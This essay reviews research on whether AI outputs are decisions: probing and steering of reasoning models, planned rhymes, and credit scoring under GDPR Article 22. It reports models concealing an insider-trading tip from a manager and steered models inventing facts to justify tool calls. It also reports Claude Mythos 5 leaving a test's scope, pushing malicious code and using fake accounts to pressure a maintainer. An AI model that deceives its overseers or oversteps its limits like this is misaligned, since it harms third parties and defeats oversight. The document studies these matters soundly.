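Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. Two judges picking at random would agree 1 time in 6. Esakkiraja and colleagues give 1 in 36, which is the probability of both picking one particular category. The judges agreed far more often than 1 time in 6, so the pattern is probably real.

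However, these experiments do not show that the choice was settled before the reasoning. The researchers calculated the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the request and throughout its response. Steering may have changed the reasoning sentence by sentence until it led to a tool call. Qwen3-4B's results on When2Call fit this explanation. Without a chain of thought, steering induced tool calls in 29% of cases instead of 62%, and prevented them in 18% instead of 49%. If the reasoning only justified a choice already made, removing it should not have made the model so much harder to steer. A more direct test would be to give the steered "Baby Shark" reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and see whether that copy sets the volume.

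### The answer or the next word?

A model that compares several candidate answers in its chain of thought has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that seems to detect the model's answer at that point might therefore be detecting only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded the activations just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. They used only runs that ended with the right answer but had not mentioned it by that point, so the next candidate and the final answer were always different. They then trained two probes on the same activations, one to identify the next candidate and the other to identify the final answer.

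| Model | Next candidate | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

The figures are the share of puzzles on which each probe was right. Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer option. For the final answer, neither model's result was far enough above chance to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

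To check whether the probe was too weak to find an answer that was there, Han and colleagues added a signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe for Qwen3.5-4B found the answer in 97.5% of cases, and in 31.7% when the signal was a tenth as strong. So it could detect an answer in that form, but the model might represent its answer in a form that the probe would miss.

This matters for Esakkiraja and colleagues' near-perfect readings at the end of the reasoning, because the model was about to write its reply or tool call. *Why2Speak* (2026) adds that a probe placed after the reasoning may pick up what the reasoning has just stated. The readings from before the reasoning are harder to explain this way, because the model was only about to write the opening of its chain of thought.

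Han and colleagues also found a contrasting case, in which a probe could read Qwen3-8B's final answer before the model's reasoning had mentioned any option. The questions were multiple-choice, and the probe could draw on all the reasoning so far. Probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, and by 23 when predicting the next option the model would mention. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. It was therefore reading the model's own answer rather than the correct one, which is good evidence that the model represented its answer.

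Nobody knows why the two experiments came out differently, because the model, the task, the probe and the points of measurement all differed. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but their new probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles.

Han and colleagues' attempts to show cause and effect were no more conclusive. They first steered Qwen3.5-4B towards a different answer just before it wrote its answer, when changing it should have been easy. The answer didn't change in any of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the method. They then replaced all the activations at one layer of the network, just before the model named a candidate, with those from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. This suggests that the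 answer doesn't simply follow whichever candidate the model mentions. They call this test exploratory because they hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

### Planned rhymes

Better evidence that models prepare words in advance comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model often ended the line with "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. When they added activity for "green", the model could end the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme.

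This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the representation changed what the model wrote. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that claims about planning need this kind of evidence. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but writing that sequence takes no planning. They require that the representation cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it.

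In the researchers' simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually chose correctly, and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. Smaller Qwen3 models often failed. When completing rhyming couplets, even the larger models studied did little to prepare for the rhyme.

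Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What's the plan?*, concluding that even models with a billion parameters plan ahead. They point out that the Anthropic study used a small number of examples from one closed model, and they tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. By steering the models at a single token near the end of the first line, they could usually change the rhyme at the end of the second. In one case, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

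Part of the disagreement may be about where the plan is. Suppose a first line ends with "fright". A model could choose "night" at the line break, or it could write most of the second line and only then use "fright" to find a rhyme. Changing the model's activations at "fright" would change the rhyme in both cases, so Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word and the line break separately. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. The replacement changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts, though the test used just five pairs of poems.

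A planned rhyme may not be settled either. Suppressing a plan changes the line, but the experiments don't show that a model would keep to its plan if the words it wrote before the rhyme made the rhyme awkward.

### When does the answer stop changing?

Another way to find out when a model's answer is settled is to cut its chain of thought short and make it answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and trained probes on their activations. They compared both methods with another language model that saw only the reasoning so far and had to identify the answer that reasoning pointed to.

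On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers often gave the final answer almost from the start, well before the written reasoning showed it. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", a probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

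The results were different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The forced answers and the probes' readings started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the text, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Some easier questions also showed real changes. On one, the probe's reading first matched the answer that was right for an old version of Python, then switched at about the point where the difference between versions came up in the reasoning.

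In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer, and measured its confidence in that answer. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, and often 13% to 23% of the way through in a Gemma 4 model. After the boundary, the model often hedged and rechecked, but its forced answer hardly changed.

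The study excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so it covers only cases in which the reasoning contributed to the answer. It supports the view that an answer can be settled halfway through the reasoning, but it cannot show how often an answer is settled before the reasoning begins. *Why2Speak*, which studied models that can choose not to act, also found that the choice formed late in the reasoning.

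Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text affected the answer by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about competition maths problems. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed earlier numbers, they cut off everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed later numbers, it still had all the earlier text. Even so, changing half the later numbers changed the answer 28% of the time, perhaps because the model copied a changed number where its reasoning had restated the result. Whatever the reason, the answer was stable when the model's own later text agreed with it, but it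 was not completely settled at the boundary.

A forced answer also shows only what the model would output if it had to stop there. Further reasoning might change that answer, just as a student who would answer "B" if the exam ended now might find a mistake with another minute of checking.

### Do the written reasons report the cause?

A language model's answer may still depend on the reasoning it writes, even when a probe can predict that answer beforehand. Cox and colleagues placed a probe just before the reasoning began, and on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, it scored an AUROC of at least 0.988 in all five models. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis rarely changed the answer, so the models did not need to write reasons to reach it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed the answer more than half the time in every model, so the answer was not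 settled before the reasoning, though it was probably already represented.

On logic puzzles, the same kind of probe scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning tended to help most on these questions. With a chain of thought, Gemma 2 9B improved from 65% to 90% correct on logic, but hardly improved on anachronisms. Models seem to work out some answers as they write, mainly when they couldn't have answered straight away.

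Written reasons can also control actions. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied a driving model that writes its reasoning before choosing a manoeuvre. When they replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera images unchanged, the model's navigation score fell from 72% to 12%. Agents in simple grid worlds similarly followed reasoning that researchers had inserted, as the earlier experiment found. Both experiments show that a model will follow reasons supplied by someone else, but they do not show that its own reasons normally determine what it does.

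Lin and colleagues also trained models to give the action first and then explain it, and the stronger models performed better that way. An explanation written after the action cannot have caused it, however sensible the explanation sounds. So a developer who chooses the order of the output also decides whether the written reasons can affect the action.

Reasons that affect an answer can still leave out its main cause. In the "Baby Shark" case, the reasoning may well have led the model to set the volume, but it could not include any reference to the steering that had shaped it. Similar omissions occur without steering. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put hints in test questions. When models used a hint, their written reasons acknowledged this less than 20% of the time.

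Steering sometimes made Cox and colleagues' models state correct facts and then give an answer that did not follow from them. In those cases, steering must have changed the answer without working through the stated reasons. But Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may have come from steering the final word directly, because they steered throughout the response, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did.

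To show that an answer was settled in advance, an experiment would have to find that the answer changes when only the model's state before the reasoning is changed, and stays the same when only the reasoning is changed. None of these studies ran both tests on the same answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) comes closer to the first test than a probe does. Removing the direction associated with the answer from a model's activations changed whether it answered correctly in up to 55% of cases in one setting. This shows that the model was using the information, but not that its answer could no longer change.

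### From small open models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's activations and enough computing power to record them. Esakkiraja and colleagues' two main models have four and nine billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, so their results are the best available guide to large reasoning models. They also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On MMLU, the answer was generally readable earlier in larger models, probably because they can answer more of the questions without having to work them out.

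A question that takes a small model several steps may therefore be simple recall for a large one, so I don't expect the largest models to need their written reasoning as much as Qwen3-4B does on the same questions. But people also give the largest models harder work, and on hard enough problems these models may depend on their reasoning just as small models do on easy ones.

Model family matters as well as size. Gemma-3-27B used its representation of the rhyme at the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, did not. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended mainly on model family. Training matters too. Cox and colleagues could steer ordinary chat models but had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. A result from one small model is good evidence that something can happen but poor evidence of how often it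 happens in a different model, and outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models.

The studies also provide little evidence about long tasks. Scalena and colleagues did not test models that use tools, and they warn that such tasks may have no single commitment boundary. The booking agent could have settled on searching the timetable before it wrote anything, but it could not have settled on the £62 train until the search results listed it.

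## What does calling an output a decision explain?

A customer who has missed one payment applies for a 24-month loan. The credit model from the first section estimates her risk of default at 0.20, and the bank refuses her because this is above its cut-off of 1/6. If she asks why and a clerk replies that the model decided against her, she learns very little, because she might want to know at least five things.

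| Kind of explanation | Answer for this customer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics of the function | 0.03 × 24 + 0.5 × 1 − 2.6 = −1.38, which converts to 0.20, and 0.20 is above 1/6 |
| Internal mechanism | The program compared her score with a stored cut-off, without working out what lending to her would cost |
| Training history | Past borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often, so training gave missed payments a positive weight |
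| The system's reasons | It took her for a one-in-five risk and wanted to avoid losing money |
| Justification | Lending to people at this risk loses the bank 200 on average, and missed payments are a fair thing to consider |

She can also see from the arithmetic that if she had not missed a payment, her score would have been 0.13 and the bank would have approved the loan.

These answers can vary independently. A program that calculated the expected loss on each loan would refuse the same people by a different mechanism. If an engineer had typed in the parameters by hand, the model would have a different history but give the same scores. If the missed payment was the bank's own clerical error, the sum is still correct and the program still ran as intended, but the refusal is no longer justified. Conversely, a coin toss might turn away someone whom any careful lender would have refused.

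Saying that the model "decided" to refuse suggests that it had reasons. This explains the refusal only if talking about its reasons adds something to an account of the model's arithmetic and history.

### Explaining a model by its reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that describing a model's output as a decision made for reasons often explains enough for someone to judge whether it was justified. Such explanations take Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as acting on beliefs and goals. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed most members than from scans of the members' brains at crucial moments before the vote. A large neural network resembles a brain in that an expert can write down every step of its calculation and still not understand it. If a network takes over an official's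 job, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand a deeper explanation of the network's decisions than of the official's.

Zerilli asks that an explanation be short enough to follow and that it let people predict what the system will do with other inputs. The second requirement tests whether a short explanation is correct, because anyone who has correctly named the factors behind a decision should be able to say what would happen if they came up again. Researchers found, for example, that a model trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow, since the wolves in its training pictures mostly stood in snow. The explanation "It believed that snow means a wolf" is short, and from it we can predict that the model will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. It also shows that the model had a bad reason for its answer.

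Zerilli claims only that something in models plays a role similar to belief when people interpret them, not that models literally have beliefs. The models' aims are trivial compared with people's. A parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, but a parole model has no ulterior motives and only assigns risk scores.

This approach partly works for the refused loan. The explanation "It took her for a one-in-five risk and wanted to avoid losing money" correctly predicts that the bank's software will refuse the next applicant with the same score. But it wrongly predicts that the software would approve her if defaults cost the bank much less. The software would go on refusing her until someone moved the cut-off. The bank is the one trying to avoid losses, and a customer who attributes that aim to the model may complain to the wrong party.

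Zerilli also accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs works just as well if it is short and predicts accurately. "Missed payments raise the score, and the bank refuses anyone above 1/6" meets both conditions. The argument therefore supports using short, testable explanations more than calling the output a decision.

Zerilli thinks deeper explanations are necessary when a system malfunctions or when nobody can make sense of its reasons. A medical model might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often than others. Doctors who know only that the model "believes" this cannot tell whether to act on it. They also need to know that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which probably accounts for the pattern.

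### Can a function have reasons?

A more basic objection is that a model is the wrong sort of thing to have reasons. Buijsman argues that a machine-learning model is an abstract mathematical object, so strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything, just as 2 and 2 do not cause 4. Many philosophers hold that the reason for which a person acts is a cause of the action. If both views are right, a model cannot act for a reason. Buijsman argues only for the claim about causes and does not discuss beliefs or reasons.

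The objection applies to the claim that the function decided, but not to the claim that the bank's computer did, because the computer ran a program on a particular afternoon and produced a refusal. Buijsman agrees that running software involves real causes, and adds that its results match the function's only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. A mismatch could affect an applicant close to the cut-off, since Zhang and Chu found that the way a computer rounds numbers can change a decision.

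Buijsman keeps much of ordinary explanation by replacing causes with dependence. The output depends on the input, and the function that maps inputs to outputs depends on the training data and the fitting procedure. Early facial recognition systems, for example, were far less accurate for people with darker skin. We can explain why a system misidentified one woman by showing how its output depends on her photograph, and why it often fails for people who look like her by pointing to its training data, which consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. Adding more varied faces to the data significantly reduced the gap in accuracy.

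There are also patterns that hold whatever anyone decides. Suppose that 30% of applicants in group A would default and 10% in group B. In both groups, a model refuses 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay. It then refuses

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

of group A and, by the same sum, 26% of group B. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the model, or its makers, had decided to be harder on group A. But when default rates differ and error rates are the same, the totals have to differ too, unless the model refuses defaulters and repayers equally often, which would make it useless. Buijsman calls this explanation by constraint. The makers still have a choice about which kind of equality to give up, and a customer can reasonably ask them to defend it.

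### A justification without an explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people like the refused customer have more use for a justification than for an explanation. They rely on the distinction Sterkenburg applied to developers, between motivating reasons and justifying (or "normative") reasons. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, knowing that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

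Babic and colleagues think that popular methods for explaining models are presented as supplying motivating reasons but cannot supply them. One of these, LIME, explains a single output of a complicated model by fitting a simple straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around that case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that extra income greatly reduces the estimated risk for poorer applicants and hardly affects it for richer ones. For Steve, who earns £20,000, LIME's formula takes two percentage points off the risk for each extra £1,000. For Stacey, who earns £60,000, it takes off a tenth of a point. These are two different formulas for the same model, which uses neither to estimate risk.

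The finding about wolves and snow also came from LIME. Zerilli calls it a very pure case of explaining a decision by a belief, whereas Babic and colleagues see LIME's explanations as rationalisation after the fact. Both descriptions go too far. Steve's formula can be accurate about small changes to his income, so it shows how the output depends on the input near his case, but not that the model had a motive.

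Babic and colleagues compare the review of a model to an appeal. An appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge secretly favours the police. Similarly, doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. A transparent model can still be indefensible. If a simple rule for allocating donated organs used fair criteria but also marked down anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood the rule would trust it less.

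To justify a refusal, the bank would have to defend how its use of the model distributes benefits and harms. Babic and colleagues leave open whether to judge the process, the outcomes or both. They note that drawing lots may be a fair way to allocate scarce vaccines in an emergency but is normally a bad way to allocate organs. They also doubt that software could provide the justification, because data about past cases cannot determine which moral principle should take priority.

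However, someone who looks only at the result may miss a bad method. When the animal classifier labels a wolf in the snow as a wolf, anyone can justify the label by pointing at the wolf, yet the same method will fail on the next husky in the snow. Babic and colleagues partly address this by requiring a model to be reliable as well as justifiable. But testers can establish reliability only for the kinds of case they think of trying, and they are more likely to try huskies in the snow if they know what the model relies on. The analogy with appeals has a similar exception, since Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

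### When a later answer reports no earlier choice

Zerilli can ignore hidden motives because the models in question, such as those that rate prisoners, are too simple to have any. Ignoring hidden motives is less safe with language models, because they produce text that looks like lying. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asks what such text is evidence of.

The paper begins with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it writes that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it writes that it will admit this. Neither coin affects the other, but a quarter of the time the machine writes that it will trade and keep quiet about it, which reads like a plan to deceive.

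A guessing game shows how a language model can appear to have made a choice it never made. A prompt lists ten numbered options and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Some questions later, someone asks which option it chose. Shkolnikov tried this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The text before the final question, including "DONE", was the same each time, so each model's internal state was also the same. Yet each model's answers were spread across the ten options. If the model had already settled on one, it should have favoured that one every time.

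The models could stick to a secret choice when the instructions stated one. When the instructions said it was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. If an option came up by chance and became part of the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of cases. When asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for whichever option had come up.

So a model's report that it chose something earlier is not evidence that it did. Evidence of an internal commitment has to come from the model's earlier state, where researchers look for it with probes and steering. The models in the game had to reply at once, but a model that writes private reasoning first could record a number there and would then have a real choice to report.

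Sampling software can draw a false answer even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. This sometimes happened when Shkolnikov showed the same models an equipment log and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings ruled out unlikely answers, so the false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one draw in five was false. How often a model appears to lie therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, which are outside the model.

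### The insider-trading case

Even if a model favours a false answer, it may simply be mistaken. To test whether the prospect of misleading someone affects its choice, Shkolnikov adapted a 2023 experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader. In the new version, an automated trader called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys the shares and makes a profit. Amy, a manager, then asks whether Alpha had private information.

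Shkolnikov measured how the model's probability was divided between the honest answer and the concealing one:

preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

If concealing has a probability of 0.30 and admitting has 0.60, the preference for concealing is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.60), or 0.33. This measure doesn't depend on which output happens to be sampled.

In some versions, the instructions said that Amy already knew about the tip, so denying it could not fool her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when she did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. No money depended on the answer in this comparison. So the models, unlike a pair of coins, responded to whether Amy could be misled.

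The effect depended heavily on how Amy worded her question. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "Yes" meant admitting the tip, but 8 and 1 when "No" meant admitting it. The wording would hardly deter a person determined to deceive Amy, so the models' behavior may not reflect a steady plan.

Another comparison makes a plan look even less likely. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. In questions where "Yes" meant admitting the tip, this raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the profit. The preference also rose by 3 points when hiding the tip would lose the profit, although a plan to maximise returns should have made Gemma more honest in that case. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, because checks showed that the models had not reliably tracked how the payoffs worked.

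### Where the aim came from

A model might conceal the tip in order to mislead Amy and still have got the idea from its instructions, like an actor reading a dishonest character's lines. Shkolnikov calls the source of an aim or strategy its provenance. In a test of provenance, one version of the instructions told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that it would forfeit them if its report named a private source. Another version also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving the models only the aim and leaving them to find the tactic themselves.

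Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far has shown a deceptive aim that originated in a model, because the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software could always have supplied it. This is correct, but it is hard to imagine a result that would meet the standard, because everything a model does, apart from chance, comes from its training and its input. The woman in the earlier example who refused a bribe has honesty of her own, even though she got it from her parents.

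It is easier to test how far an aim persists. If the aim disappears when someone rewrites the prompt, it belonged to the role the prompt described, but if it survives many different prompts, there is a good case for attributing it to the model, wherever it came from. Shkolnikov suggests a similar check for agents, whose software may keep restarting the model until it finishes a task. If the agent stops before finishing once that software is removed, the persistence was not the model's own. Where an aim came from still matters to a developer who has to fix an unwanted one, because rewriting a prompt takes minutes, while removing a habit from a model may require retraining it.

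Results like these also bear on a dispute about vocabulary. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against repeating the mistake by describing what a model wanted or believed from a few transcripts.

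The warning is a good one, but it does not rule out mental terms that make predictions, the kind Dennett and Zerilli defend. "The model wants to mislead Amy" predicts that the model will conceal less when she already knows about the tip, and both models did, though Qwen only barely with one wording. It also predicts that the wording should make little difference, which was wrong. A single transcript of Alpha denying the tip could not have shown either result.

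### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

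In August, AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI then replayed the situation to investigate. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When asked, the model answered that it would be. But when the researchers changed the summary to make clear the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

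This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. It could also recognise the harm, since it did so when asked. Chance is a poor explanation too. When Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record of the test, it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). If the four models faced much the same situation, something about Mythos 5 must have contributed to the difference.

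It remains unclear what the model took to be true during the attack. It may have treated the notice about a real person as part of the exercise. AISI describes the model's reasoning as "motivated", partly because it mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. One-sided mistakes are good evidence of a bias, but as Shkolnikov points out about a different study, they do not show that the bias serves an aim. A model that had met mostly simulated targets in training might make the same mistakes out of habit.

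The model's separate answer about harm doesn't settle the matter either, because the question added new text, as in the guessing game. The answer shows what the model would say when asked, not what it represented as it attacked. The replays also don't show whether the model's reasoning led to the attack or was only a rationalization of it, as the steered models' reasoning seemed to be in the previous section.

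The training history is also uncertain. The testers gave the model the aim of retrieving the data but did not sanction the attack on the maintainer, and the model could have learned such tactics in more than one stage of training. After investigating other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The maintainer can know that the attack was unjustified without answering any of these questions.

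Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A test that the newer models did not recognise as a test would help to separate these explanations, because an improvement from training should still appear.

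## Who has decided when people act on a model's output?

Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, uses the following example to ask who made a decision, and when. Someone resolves to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30% chance of rain. On Tuesday their phone shows 40%, so they take the umbrella. The forecast might have made the decision, or the person might have made it, either on Tuesday morning or when they adopted the rule.

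Each answer explains something different. The forecast explains why the person took the umbrella on Tuesday but not on Monday, when the chance of rain was 10%. The rule explains why 40% was enough. The person's choice on Tuesday morning explains very little, unless they sometimes look at the sky and ignore the phone. If they leave the umbrella at home and get soaked, it would be absurd to blame the phone. Williamson thinks that whoever adopted the rule remains responsible, because they freely delegated the daily details to a machine.

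This seems right about responsibility, but people can adopt a rule without knowing what it will do. Williamson writes that the person has chosen to risk rain three times out of ten, but 30% is the highest risk the rule allows on a day without an umbrella. If half of those days have a forecast of 10% and half have 30%, and the forecasts are calibrated, it will rain on 20% of them.

A rule's effects can also change when the rule does not. If the weather service updates its model, and mornings that used to get a 28% chance of rain now get 33%, the person will carry the umbrella more often without having decided anything new. Similarly, a bank that buys its credit scores from another company may approve different applicants after that company updates its model, even if the bank keeps the same rule. But the person with the umbrella gets wet when their own rule fails, while an applicant goes without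 a loan when the bank's rule fails.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

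The best-known case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and a rough account of its method but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

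The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court thought the word broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. The Court also considered the score's effect on people significant, because a court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

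The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. People who are subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ this information. The bank might have had to, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so it probably couldn't have done so.

The Court argued from the purpose of the law and did not ask whether SCHUFA's software weighed options or formed intentions, so the credit model from the first section, which does neither, could qualify as making decisions. Under the ruling, whether a score is a decision also depends on what other people do with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a fixed score, while staff at the other treat the score as one of 20 things to consider. The score is a decision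 at the first bank and probably not at the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing for both. Timaite and Castelle's view that agency depends on the setting describes this legal category well, whether or not it is a good theory of agency.

The Court did not define how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. It left open the possibility that the bank's refusal also counts as an automated decision, so the ruling doesn't exempt banks. The Court says in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the Wiesbaden court must determine whether German law contains a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it does, because the German statute regulates the use of such scores but not their calculation.

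### What the customer can find out

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what "meaningful information" must include, in a case involving another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a contract that cost ten euros a month. As Rijo explains, the Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or a court.

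The Court said that handing over a formula would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, the bank could tell the refused customer in the previous section that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. That would help her check the data and challenge the refusal, but it would not show that the bank was right to count missed payments so heavily. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the new standard.

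Article 22 may soon change. It currently gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by automated means alone. In November 2025, as part of a larger package (file 2025/0360), the European Commission proposed a version that instead lists the conditions under which a company may make such decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, left this change out.

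A compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the wording about a right but says that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), takes the same position. Under this change, customers could no longer argue, as they can now, that automation was unnecessary because a clerk could have read the application. They would still have the right to ask for a person to step in. The drafts also do not change what counts as a decision, so the SCHUFA ruling should still stand.

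The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its old form. The EU dealt separately with the package's amendments to its AI Act, which are already in force. The UK has gone further, and since February 2026 its law has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

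### When does a score decide?

A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision, but that person must have real influence over it. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review does not count. Outsiders can't easily distinguish an officer who simply follows the score from one who reads the file and agrees with the score.

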